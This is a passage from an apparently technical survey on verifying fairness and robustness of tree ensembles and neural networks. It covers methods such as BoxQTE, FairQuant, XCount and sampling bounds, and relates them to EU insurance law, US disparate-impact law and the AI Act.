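Tree ensembles have an advantage here because the volume of a box is just the product of its sides. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, use this in BoxQTE, a method for computing the fair share of the domain. In its simplest form, an input is fair if changing its protected attributes cannot change the decision. BoxQTE works as follows:

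1. The SMT solver Z3 finds an output configuration, and BoxQTE computes its box. An added constraint then excludes this configuration, so that the solver finds a new one each time.
2. For each box, the solver looks for partner boxes with the opposite decision that an applicant could reach by changing only protected attributes.
3. BoxQTE computes the part of the first box that violates fairness. For each unprotected feature, this is the overlap between the intervals of the two boxes. If the first box covers incomes from 40 to 60 and its partner covers 50 to 80, the violating part covers 50 to 60.
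4. The violating parts for different partners can overlap, so BoxQTE measures the volume of their union instead of adding up their volumes.

These steps also give anytime bounds. A box that BoxQTE has not yet checked could be entirely unfair or entirely fair, so

(checked volume − violating volume) ÷ total volume ≤ fair share ≤ (total volume − violating volume) ÷ total volume.

The domain of the loan model has an area of 62 × 100 = 6,200. BoxQTE gives priority to the largest boxes, which leads to these bounds:

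| Box checked | Area | Violating part | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and over, income under 40 | 2,000 | 0 | 32.3% | 100% |
| 30 and over, income 60 and over | 2,000 | 2,000 | 32.3% | 67.7% |
| 30 and over, income 40 to under 60 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32.3% | 51.6% |
| Under 30, income under 40 | 480 | 0 | 40.0% | 51.6% |
| Under 30, income 60 and over | 480 | 480 | 40.0% | 43.9% |
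| Under 30, income 40 to under 60 | 240 | 240 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

If the lender only wanted to know whether at least half of the domain is fair, BoxQTE could stop after the fifth box. Checking large boxes first mainly helps users who stop early. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the gap between the bounds after 250 seconds was 0.014 with this order and 0.605 without it.

BoxQTE also handles the weaker fairness rule of Athavale and colleagues, which allows small differences in unprotected features and ignores inputs where the model's confidence is low. A tolerance widens the partner's interval in step 3. If two applicants to the loan model may differ by up to 10 in income, everyone with an income above 30 is close to someone with a different age and the opposite decision, so the fair share falls from 40% to 30%. No model that uses income can satisfy a strict rule with such a tolerance, but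 the share still measures how far a model is from satisfying it.

The confidence threshold has the opposite effect and can be misleading. With a threshold of 80%, the calculation counts only the applicants with sums of −3, 0 and 4, who cover an area of 2,720. Violations cover 240 of that area, so the fair share rises to 91%. The model has not changed, but the calculation leaves out 56% of the domain, including most of the applicants for whom age changes the decision. A fair share with a threshold is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how much of the domain the threshold excludes.

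### Splitting the domain until the parts are fair

Earlier methods for neural networks, such as DeepGemini and FairQuant, start with the whole domain as one region. If a region contains no violation, they count it towards the fair share. Otherwise, they split it and check the parts.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with a small network that makes hiring decisions based on gender, an interview score from 1 to 5, and 0 to 5 years of experience. Each of the 30 combinations of score and experience gives one pair to compare, a woman and a man. FairQuant first separates the scores of 4 and 5 from the rest and proves that the network makes the same decision for both people in all 12 of these pairs. After another split, it proves the same for the six pairs with a score of 3. At least 60% of the pairs are therefore fair, while those with scores of 1 and 2 remain undecided.

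FairQuant computes its bounds by interval analysis, which is much faster than Fairify's SMT queries. Kim and colleagues report that FairQuant often finished within seconds on networks for which Fairify proved little or nothing in 30 minutes.

Splitting works less well if the cuts do not match the boundaries of the fair region. Suppose a method repeatedly halves the income range of the loan model. It proves fairness first for incomes up to 25, then up to 37.5, and later up to 39.06. The lower bound approaches 40% but never reaches it. The method also keeps splitting the incomes above 40, although every part of that range contains violations.

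FairQuant can give an upper bound on the fair share as well as a lower one. It can prove that every pair in a region gets different decisions, and subtracting the share of such regions from 100% gives the upper bound. If FairQuant treated age as two groups, it could settle the incomes from 75 to 100 in the loan model at once. Zhao and colleagues criticise refinement methods for giving only a lower bound, which is true of the version they built for tree ensembles because it records only the fair regions.

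To compare the approaches, Zhao and colleagues trained gradient-boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3 on five datasets covering income, bank marketing, reoffending, credit risk and law students. They gave each method 600 seconds per setting. The table shows how many settings each method solved exactly.

| Setting | BoxQTE | Halving a random feature | Splitting at the trees' thresholds | Thresholds, then halving |
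|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tolerance (10 settings) | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Tolerance of 10% of each numerical range (15 settings) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average time | 131 s | 495 s | 228 s | 499 s |

Without a tolerance, splitting at the trees' thresholds was nearly as good as BoxQTE, and it was faster in three of the ten settings. BoxQTE's advantage is therefore mainly in the settings with a tolerance. The loan model shows why these are difficult for the other methods. With a tolerance of 10, violations start at an income of 30, where no tree has a threshold. Splitting at thresholds leaves the incomes from 0 to 40 as one region, which contains violations, so the method does not prove any region fair. This matches the results for the income dataset, where the gap between the bounds stayed at 0.99 or more.

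In the settings without a tolerance, the fair share ranged from 91.8% for age in the bank marketing model to 100%. For race and gender in the income model, and for gender in the law student model, BoxQTE proved in less than 0.1 seconds that the attribute never changes the decision, probably because no tree uses it. With a tolerance, the law student model took more than 540 of the 600 seconds. The number of boxes generally grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble, so exact answers for models with several hundred trees are probably infeasible to compute.

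### Counting regions

Naik and colleagues count regions instead of measuring their volume. Their tool, XCount, describes each region with a Boolean vector, a list of yes-or-no answers to each comparison in the ensemble. For the loan model, the comparisons are "income under 40", "income under 60" and "age under 30". A 25-year-old with an income of 50 has the vector (no, yes, yes). An income under 40 is also under 60, so only six of the eight vectors can occur, one for each box of the loan model.

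A region is sensitive if some other region has the same answers for all unprotected features, differs in at most d answers about protected ones, and has an output that differs by more than G. For the loan model with d = 1 and G = 2, XCount would count four sensitive regions, because age changes the sum by 3 at incomes under 60 and by 2 at higher incomes. Because XCount compares outputs rather than decisions, this count includes the two regions with incomes under 40, where the lender refuses everyone, but excludes the two with incomes of at least 60, where age reverses the decision.

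The limit d can also make XCount miss unfair treatment. If the trees split age at 30, 40 and 50, a 25-year-old and a 35-year-old differ in one answer, but a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old differ in three. With d = 1, which Naik and colleagues used in their main experiments, XCount would never compare the 25-year-old with the 55-year-old.

XCount represents the trees as algebraic decision diagrams, which are graphs in which a fixed order of yes-or-no questions leads to a number. Each diagram stores identical parts only once, and a program can add or subtract two diagrams directly. A single diagram for a whole ensemble quickly becomes too large for memory, so XCount solves a separate subproblem for each pair of answers about the protected features that it has to compare.

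The loan model has only one subproblem, comparing applicants under 30 with those of 30 and over. XCount fixes the answer about age, removes the branches that no longer apply, and subtracts the outputs tree by tree:

- Tree 1 does not use age, so its difference is 0.
- Tree 2 gives 2 − (−1) = 3.
- Tree 3 gives 0 for incomes under 60 and −2 − 3 = −5 from 60 upward.

The total difference is 3 for incomes under 60 and −2 otherwise. Subtracting first keeps the diagrams small, because trees that do not use the protected feature cancel out.

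The same region can occur in more than one subproblem, so adding up the subproblems' counts could count it more than once. XCount keeps a random sample of the sensitive regions found so far, in which each region appears with a known probability p. Before adding regions from a new subproblem, it removes from the sample any that the subproblem also contains, so that none gets an extra chance of selection. When the sample becomes too large, XCount halves p and discards each region with probability one half. The final estimate is the size of the sample divided by p. For example, a sample of 5,000 regions with p = 1/1,024 gives an estimate of 5.12 million.

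The estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. The required sample size hardly depends on the number of regions. For ε = δ = 0.1, sampling about 6,600 regions is enough.

Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using models with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, XCount solved 1,552, compared with 721 for the next best tool, a general-purpose program for exact counting. Where the exact count was known, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. But XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 different comparisons, and some of the models had over 4,000.

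Counting regions does not measure the volume of inputs or the share of people they contain. In the loan model, age changes the decision in four of the six regions, or 67%, but these cover 60% of the area. Suppose training had added a fourth tree that splits income at 10, 20 and 30 but gives 0 in every leaf. The model would have 12 regions, and age would change the decision in only 33% of them, even though every decision would stay the same.

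Naik and colleagues suggest that XCount could check whether a credit model is sensitive on at most 1% of the input space, as a regulator might require. The tool cannot currently do this because it does not account for the size of the regions. Comparing counts between models also requires using the same regions for each model. To test whether regularisation, a penalty on complexity during training, reduces the number of sensitive regions, Naik and colleagues therefore divided the domain at the thresholds of all the models they compared. They found that stronger regularisation did lead to fewer sensitive regions.

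### Weighing regions by population

If we know what share of a group falls in each box of a tree ensemble, we can calculate the group's acceptance rate by adding up the shares in the boxes where the lender grants a loan. For neural networks, the regions are polytopes, and the verifier has to integrate a population density (how common different inputs are) over them.

*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) first computes the polytopes in which a network accepts members of each group, then measures how many people would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group. Integrating the density directly was too slow beyond two dimensions, so the method divides the input space into a grid, computes the volume of each polytope within each cell, and multiplies it by the density there. This introduces a small error,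 and the grid grows quickly with the number of features. With ten intervals for each of 11 continuous features, it has 10^11 cells.

Their results also show that volume cannot always replace population weights. In each of 16 trials, they trained networks in several ways and ranked them by both measures. The same network came out fairest by both measures in 11 trials. In the other five, a developer using volume would have chosen a different network from one using population weights.

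Weighted model integration is a more general method. A logical formula describes the model and the property, and a weight function gives the density. The method finds every region that satisfies the formula, integrates the density over each, and adds up the results. Suppose the density of incomes among younger applicants to the loan model falls in a straight line from its highest value at 0 to zero at 100. Their acceptance rate is the share with an income from 40 to under 60, which is (60² − 40²) ÷ 100² = 20%. A second integral gives the rate for older applicants, and dividing one rate by the other gives the ratio for demographic parity.

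Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, applied this to a small network that predicts whether someone earns more than $35,000 from hours worked, years of experience and hourly wage. They generated the training data with lower hourly wages for women. The network did not take sex as an input, so it would pass any check of individual fairness with sex as the protected attribute. But the population model included sex, and the acceptance ratio fell sharply as the network became more accurate. A group measure can therefore detect discrimination through proxies without a list of proxy features.

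Morettin and colleagues identify two obstacles to using the method on larger models. The number of polytopes can grow exponentially, and computing even one polytope's exact volume becomes hard as the number of dimensions grows. Their timing experiments used only three inputs. They checked whether random changes near a given point had at least a 10% chance of altering a network's decision. For the least robust points and the largest changes, the exact method took 84 minutes on average, and dividing the problem into well-chosen parts reduced this to 46 minutes.

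PV, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, uses branch and bound to divide the input space into boxes, whose probabilities are much easier to compute than those of polytopes. If bounds on the network's output prove that it accepts everyone in a box, PV adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the acceptance rate. If they prove that it refuses everyone, PV subtracts the probability from the upper bound. It splits the remaining boxes further.

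Bounds on the two rates give bounds on their ratio. Suppose PV has shown that the acceptance rate is between 28% and 33% for younger applicants and between 38% and 41% for older ones. The ratio is then between 28/41 = 0.68 and 33/38 = 0.87, so it could still be above or below a required minimum of 0.8. Once the bounds tighten to 29.5–30.5% and 39.5–40.5%, the ratio is at most 0.77, which proves that the model fails the requirement.

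*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* reports that an earlier SMT-based method for group fairness had been demonstrated only on networks with up to three inputs and two hidden units. PV took 21 seconds on average for a set of robustness queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 hidden units. SpaceScanner, an earlier tool for probabilistic verification, took 33 minutes.

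### When sampling is enough

Sampling can estimate an acceptance rate without dividing the domain at all. Draw n applicants at random from the population, run the model on each, and calculate the share who get a loan. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, this share is within t of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2t²).

About 38,000 sampled applicants are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. This number does not depend on how many features, trees or units the model has, so the share can be estimated even though computing it exactly is #P-hard. Reducing the error by a factor of ten, however, takes a hundred times as many samples.

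Suppose samples of 38,000 from each age group give acceptance rates of 30% and 40%. With at least 99.8% confidence, the true rates are at most 31% and at least 39%, so their ratio is at most 0.795, which is below 0.8. This takes 76,000 runs of the model, which is quick even for models far too large for the exact methods.

Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty for high-risk applications. But these bounds are certain only about the integral, and the density being integrated may not match the real population. Morettin and colleagues fitted their population density to 10,000 generated people. A rate measured directly on 10,000 people could be off by up to 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, and integrating a density fitted to the same people does not remove this uncertainty. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues object that test samples may not represent the whole population,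 but they estimated their own densities from the datasets, so any bias in those datasets would affect their results too. External demographic data would help, but test samples could also be drawn from that data.

Sampling is therefore usually the better choice for averages over a population, such as acceptance rates. Exact bounds are more useful when the requirement specifies the density, for example when a regulator prescribes it, or when the result is so close to the required ratio that sampling would take too long.

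Sampling can also estimate the share of inputs that violate individual fairness, by running the model on each sampled applicant with every possible value of the protected attribute. If the rule allows small differences in continuous features, each sample requires searching its neighbourhood, because the opposite decision could occur anywhere in it. Testing a few random points could miss that decision and make the model look fairer than it is.

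Rare violations are harder to measure by sampling. In Zhao and colleagues' credit model, changing age alters the decision for about 0.04% of inputs. A sample of 38,000 would contain about 15 of these, but an estimate guaranteed only to within one percentage point could not distinguish such a share from zero. Estimating the share to within a tenth of its value with 99.9% confidence would take about 2.7 million samples, each tested at every age. BoxQTE computed it exactly in 27 seconds. It also found the regions where the violations occur and generated almost a million examples from them in another five seconds. When no input violates a property, only an exact method can prove it, because violations can be too rare to appear in a sample.

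## Can a legal requirement be written as an objective?

Somebody has to derive the objective and constraints from the wording of the statute. This is easiest when the law bans the use of an attribute. A numerical guideline provides a formula, but the result is usually only evidence. If the law requires "appropriate" robustness, whoever runs the verifier also has to decide what counts as appropriate.

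### A ban on using an attribute

EU Directive 2004/113 forbids insurers to use sex in a way that leads to different premiums or benefits for individuals. It originally let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, and every member state did so for at least one type of insurance. Two individuals and a consumer organisation challenged the Belgian version of this exception. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), usually called Test-Achats, the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012, because an exception without a time limit conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment.

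The remaining rule concerns pairs of applicants. If P(x) is the premium for applicant x, the verifier maximises P(x₂) − P(x₁) over pairs that differ only in sex, and the model satisfies the rule if the maximum is 0. Nobody has to choose a tolerance, because even a one-euro difference violates the rule.

In 2010, the same check would have flagged lawful premiums. The lawful gap was then whatever the statistics justified, and a verifier could not have determined that from the model alone. Even now, the result is correct only if the verifier checks the right function, over the right domain, with the right constraint. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) show that each of these depends on legal details:

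- **The function.** Insurers may still use sex to set reserves and to price a portfolio as a whole. Suppose women cost an insurer 300 a year on average, men cost 500, and 40% of the customers are women. The insurer can use these figures to arrive at a premium of 420 for everyone. Its internal risk model fails the check, but the function that sets individual premiums passes, and the rule applies only to that function.
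- **The domain.** The rule covers new contracts. The automatic extension of an older contract does not count as new, so the domain has to exclude such extensions if the same model prices them.
- **The constraint.** Life and health insurers may charge different premiums based on health or family history, and may have to consider sex when they assess these. A family history of breast cancer, for example, implies a different risk for a woman than for a man. A search that keeps family history fixed and changes only sex would report this permitted difference as a violation.

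The insurer could exclude applicants with such family histories from the search, but then the proof would not cover them. The insurer also has to know which attributes the rule protects. The ruling does not affect the use of age or disability, so a gap between a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old would not violate it.

A maximum gap of zero does not show whether another feature acts as a proxy for sex. The European Commission allows insurers to use features correlated with sex "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right". Suppose a motor insurer has 100 male and 100 female customers, and 50 of the men and 10 of the women drive cars with large engines. Here are two possible explanations for the claims they make:

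| Average claims per year | Men, large engine | Women, large engine | Men, small engine | Women, small engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine size matters, sex does not | 467 | 467 | 371 | 371 |
| Sex matters, engine size does not | 500 | 300 | 500 | 300 |

In the second case, drivers with large engines cost (50 × 500 + 10 × 300) ÷ 60 = 467 on average, and the others cost (50 × 500 + 90 × 300) ÷ 140 = 371. A model that predicts average claims from engine size alone would learn the same premiums in both cases. Engine size is a risk factor in the first case and only a proxy for sex in the second, but the trained function is identical, so no search over its inputs can distinguish the two cases. Someone with the claims data could easily distinguish them by comparing men who have large engines with men who have small ones.

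In both cases, men pay 419 on average and women pay 381. This could be indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral factor puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. An insurer can justify it by showing that its aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary. A proof that the gap is zero rules out the use of sex itself as an input, but it doesn't settle whether there is unjustified indirect discrimination.

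### A ratio with a threshold

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school diploma or passes in aptitude tests for jobs in its best-paid departments. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) reports that white employees were almost ten times more likely than Black employees to meet these requirements. A search over pairs of employees who differed only in race would have found no violation, because both employees in each pair would have had the same eligibility. The Court nevertheless held that such requirements are unlawful unless the employer can show a business necessity. This type of discrimination, called disparate impact, requires no proof of intent.

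The four-fifths rule sets a numerical threshold for adverse impact. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard it as "evidence of adverse impact" if the selection rate of a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It applies to employment and does not cover age, so the loan model can only illustrate the arithmetic. The model's acceptance rates of 30% and 40% give a ratio of 0.75, which would fall below the threshold of 0.8.

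A verifier can compute both rates from the model's boxes and the population shares, but the ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is:

| Selection rates | Gap | Ratio | Below four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% and 10% | 3 points | 0.70 | yes |
| 30% and 40% | 10 points | 0.75 | yes |
| 76% and 90% | 14 points | 0.84 | no |

The last employer passes with the largest gap, although it rejects one group more than twice as often as the other. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) lists selectivity and statistical significance among the rule's limitations.

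The regulation allows exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small. If an employer selects 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 4 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.75, but one more selection from the first group would raise it to 1. Even if both groups had the same underlying selection rate of 35%, the number selected would differ between them about 81% of the time. If the employer selects 300 of 1,000 and 400 of 1,000, the ratio is still 0.75, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

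Conversely, a ratio above 0.8 can indicate adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. People who never applied are not among the model's inputs, so no calculation based on applicants can detect such discouragement.

New York City's Local Law 144 uses similar ratios for automated tools that screen job candidates. Employers must publish the results of a yearly audit, including each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, but the city sets no minimum ratio. For tools that return a score, the audit instead counts how many people in each group score above the median. The median depends on who applied, so a different pool of candidates can change the result for the same model.

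### From a ratio to a ruling

Even an undisputed ratio of 0.75 does not decide a case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, a disparate-impact claim has three steps:

1. The complaining party shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
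3. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

A verifier can help with the first step, in which the complaining party has to identify the specific practice behind the disparity. A model may be only one part of a hiring process that also includes interviews, and calculating the selection rates for the model alone isolates its contribution. The second step depends on how well the model's output predicts job performance, and measuring that requires data about employees.

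The third step also requires a search, but over possible models. Vidal and Ferry point out that many models often predict almost equally well while relying on different features, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Optimisation methods can search these models for one that also meets another requirement, such as a smaller disparity. No proof about the employer's current model can rule out a better alternative.

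The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for disparate effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion still allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. It does not address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute.

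The opinion states the executive branch's position and is not a court ruling, but enforcement had already changed. Paretti reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to close almost all charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. The people who had filed those charges would have to sue on their own.

The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the EEOC submitted a final rule for White House review on 16 October 2026. The rule would withdraw the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule. The EEOC projected in its agenda that the change would take effect in January 2027.

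Title VII remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. Some states are strengthening their own rules. New Jersey has written disparate-impact liability into rules that address automated decision tools, and Illinois has prohibited the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect. A ratio of 0.75 can therefore have different consequences depending on who brings the claim and where.

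The EEOC has also proposed to end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements. Together with its proposal to abolish a separate workforce report, this could remove the main federal requirement to collect demographic data about applicants. Without such data, nobody can calculate each group's selection rate. A search over pairs would still be possible, because it needs only the model and the domain.

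Using the ratio as a target can create another legal problem. In the earlier example, accepting everyone with an income of at least 60 meant accepting 20% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones. Reaching a ratio of 0.8 without changing the rule for older applicants would require accepting 32% of younger ones. A lower income threshold for younger applicants would achieve this, but two people with the same income could then get different decisions because of their ages. A search over pairs would report this as a violation.

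The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The Court held that this violated Title VII's ban on intentional discrimination, because the department had no strong basis in evidence to expect that it would be liable for disparate impact.

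The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, two employers could use identical models and only one would break the law, because of its reasons for choosing the model, which no analysis of the model could reveal.

### Standards without a number

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. High-risk systems include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. To verify the loan model against this requirement, someone has to choose a domain, a permitted change and a pass mark.

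Suppose the lender is concerned about errors in the recorded income and wants at least 95% of the domain to be stable, meaning that no permitted error changes the decision. For applicants under 30, the decision changes at incomes of 40 and 60. For older applicants, it changes only at 60. Measured by area, the results are:

| Incomes in the domain | Errors of less than | Stable share | At least 95%? |
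|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 2 | 95.2% | yes |
| 0 to 100 | 3 | 92.8% | no |
| 20 to 80 | 2 | 92.0% | no |

All three percentages are exact, but we can't tell from them whether the model is robust enough. The model passes the first test partly because the domain includes many applicants whose incomes are far from any threshold. A lender who wanted the model to pass could choose the widest domain and the smallest error.

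Article 15 also refers to errors and faults in general, some of which are large. If a clerk leaves out a zero, an income of 70 becomes 7. The general formula can handle this with the constraint that one income is a tenth of the other. In the loan model, every accepted applicant aged 30 or over would then be refused. Almost any sensible credit model would fail this test, so it would be better to catch such errors before they reach the model.

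ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A general method cannot determine how much error in recorded income to allow for when verifying a loan model, because that depends on how lenders collect the data and on the consequences of a wrong decision.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains another open standard. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Vidal and Ferry describe recent work that treats this as feature selection. One formulation is to find the smallest set of features that keeps the model's accuracy within a chosen tolerance. With 20 features, there are about a million possible sets.

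Whether an input is necessary again depends on the tolerance. Suppose a credit model is right 84% of the time when it uses the applicant's age and 83% of the time when it doesn't. Age is necessary if the lender may lose at most half a percentage point of accuracy, but not if it may lose two.

If verification shows that changing a feature never changes the model's output, the feature is unnecessary. A feature that does change the output may still be unnecessary. For example, age can move the loan model's sum by as much as 3, but a different model might predict repayment equally well without it.

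### Can a program check legal fairness?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that automating non-discrimination may be impossible in Europe. EU law deliberately provides no fixed, uniform framework for testing AI systems, and judges interpret it in the context of each case. The three authors still want developers to build fairness into automated systems as far as possible while leaving room for judicial interpretation. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that fairness metrics rest on often implicit normative assumptions, and that legal reasoning has the same weakness.

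One reply is that a verifier can be useful without replacing the judge. It can establish a fact that the judge then weighs, or rule out one kind of breach.

This reply works best for insurance premiums. Since Test-Achats, a maximum gap of zero has closely matched the rule on sex, and a proof excludes the most direct way of breaking that rule. But the history of the rule also supports Wachter and colleagues. The Court changed the permitted gap from "proportionate" to zero by comparing one provision of the directive with the aim of the whole directive, and a developer could not have derived that result from the text of the exception. Judges also still have to decide whether a correlated feature is "appropriate and necessary".

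Wachter and colleagues write about EU law, but the four-fifths rule supports their argument too. Although the rule has a formula and a threshold, a court still has to consider sample size, business necessity and possible alternatives. Calculating the ratio gives both sides an agreed fact to argue from, but settles only part of the first step.

The reply is much weaker for "appropriate" robustness, because a proof has no legal meaning until someone with authority accepts the chosen domain, error and pass mark. A verifier can still confirm or refute a developer's specific claim, such as a statement in the lender's documentation that income errors of less than 2 leave 95% of the domain unaffected.

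In a legal dispute, a counterexample also requires less trust than a proof. If two customers differ only in sex and the insurer's model gives them different premiums, a judge can have both applications run through the model and compare the results. To accept a proof, the judge has to trust the solver, the translation of the model, and the choice of function, domain and constraint. However, searching for a counterexample with these methods requires the model's trees or weights, which the insurer has but its customers usually do not.

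## Does a proof over an input space hold for the inputs that occur in use?

A proof may not hold for every input that occurs in use. Its domain may leave some out, such as a road in fog, or the deployed computer may round numbers that the proof treats as exact. The domain may also include inputs that don't occur. If it is defined by one range per feature, it can include an 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and a search for extremes may return such a case. An insurer shown two customers whom its model treats unequally may therefore reply that no such customers exist.

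### Impossible people

A lender can exclude the 18-year-old by requiring years of work to be at most age minus 16. Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests similar rules for census data, such as that married people must have reached the minimum age for marriage and that people who have never worked cannot be managers. Vidal and Ferry list the ability to include such knowledge as one advantage of optimisation over purely heuristic methods.

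A rule that is true of everyone does not weaken the proof, which still covers every possible applicant. But Gisolfi points out that listing all such rules would be difficult, and some are only nearly true. For example, the limit of age minus 16 excludes someone who started work in a family shop at 14.

Impossible applicants can also occur in use, because a clerk may type 30 years instead of 3. The lender can make the application form reject every entry that breaks the rule, so that the model never receives an input the proof left out. Someone then has to deal with the rejected applications.

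### Searching near the data

Many permitted inputs hardly ever occur. Varshney and colleagues give an example from a tree ensemble that recognises handwritten digits. One search for two pictures that differ only in certain pixels returned a pair of shapeless blobs, and the model classified one as a 3 and the other as an 8. In a second, more realistic pair, both pictures look like a 3. They differ in 20 pixels, and the model confidently classified one as an 8.

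To find such pairs, Varshney and colleagues use a mixed-integer program, because the pseudo-Boolean constraints of *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* are difficult to combine with a preference for realistic inputs. Their first method gives each pair a score. It cuts the range of each feature at the trees' thresholds and counts the share of the data in each interval. The score is the product of these shares over all features of both people. (The solver maximises the sum of their logarithms, because a linear program cannot multiply variables.)

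Suppose the lender from the loan model has records of 100 past applicants:

| Age | Income under 40 | Income 40 to under 60 | Income 60 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 and over | 5 | 15 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Age changes the decision at incomes of 50 and 70. The pair with an income of 50 scores (0.4 × 0.2) × (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.0096, and the pair with an income of 70 scores (0.4 × 0.4) × (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.0384. The search therefore ranks the second pair higher, although no past applicant under 30 had an income of 60 or more. The score is calculated as if age and income were independent, but here they are closely related. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that the score works less well when features depend strongly on each other.

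Their second method looks for boxes that contain no data and excludes them from the search. An SMT solver finds these boxes, starting with limits on one feature and then combining limits on several, up to a number the user sets. In the example, the method could exclude the box of applicants under 30 with an income of at least 60. The search would then return the pair with an income of 50.

Varshney and colleagues tested their tool on 36 ensembles. They report that it found pairs closer to the data than earlier methods did, and ran about ten times faster. Part of the speed comes from setting the solver's objective to maximise the gap between the two sums, which guides the search towards violations. The scoring method can't use this technique because its objective is the score.

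### What a realistic search leaves out

Scoring pairs does not weaken a proof. The score only determines which violating pair the solver selects, and if no such pair exists, the solver still has to prove that for the whole domain. Closing a box or setting a minimum score does weaken the proof, because it then covers fewer people.

Suppose the lender repairs the loan model so that age no longer matters at incomes from 40 to under 60. The search then finds no violation, but the model still refuses a 25-year-old with an income of 70 and accepts a 45-year-old with the same income. The proof does not cover this case, and the first young applicant with a high income will be unfairly refused.

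A hundred records are too few to rule out such applicants. If a box chosen in advance contains none of 100 random applicants, it could still contain up to 3% of the population, at 95% confidence. The solver searches many boxes for empty ones, and some will be empty by chance, so the 3% limit may be too low. The population can also change after the lender collects the data.

A model is also more likely to behave oddly where it had little training data. Kumar's model of lateral spreading failed in a region with only four training observations, and the football model's strange predictions near the corner flags came from 11 shots. A search restricted to regions with plenty of training data might have missed both faults.

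Gisolfi tried another restriction on a random forest trained on census data, requiring both people in a violation to lie in a box around some training example. The remaining violations involved a more even mix of groups, which suggests that one type of unfair treatment occurred mostly far from the data. Gisolfi leaves open whether these violations are more useful to developers than the full list.

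Another solution is to search the whole domain, list every violation, and check each new person against the list. Gisolfi did this for ten small forests, each with ten trees of depth 5. The list contained the regions where changing chosen attributes would make many trees change their votes at once. Between 1 and 303 of the 40,700 people in the test data fell in a listed region, depending on the forest. Checking all 40,700 people raised the total prediction time from about 35 to about 290 milliseconds.

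With this method, a developer knows that violations exist and how rarely they affect real people, and can send the affected cases to a human reviewer. But the method requires a complete list of violations, which may be infeasible for large ensembles. Gisolfi warns that an incomplete list may not be representative, because the solver does not find violations in random order.

### Fog and new road signs

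Ranges suit sensor readings such as speed and distance, which, as Flinkow and colleagues point out, have a physical meaning that individual pixels lack. A range for each pixel is a poor description of fog. In a simple physical model, fog changes the brightness of a pixel to

t × (clear brightness) + (1 − t) × (fog brightness),

where t is the share of light that gets through. Suppose a road sign has letters with a brightness of 0.2 on a background of 0.8, and the fog has a brightness of 0.9. With t = 0.5, the letters change to 0.55 and the background to 0.85.

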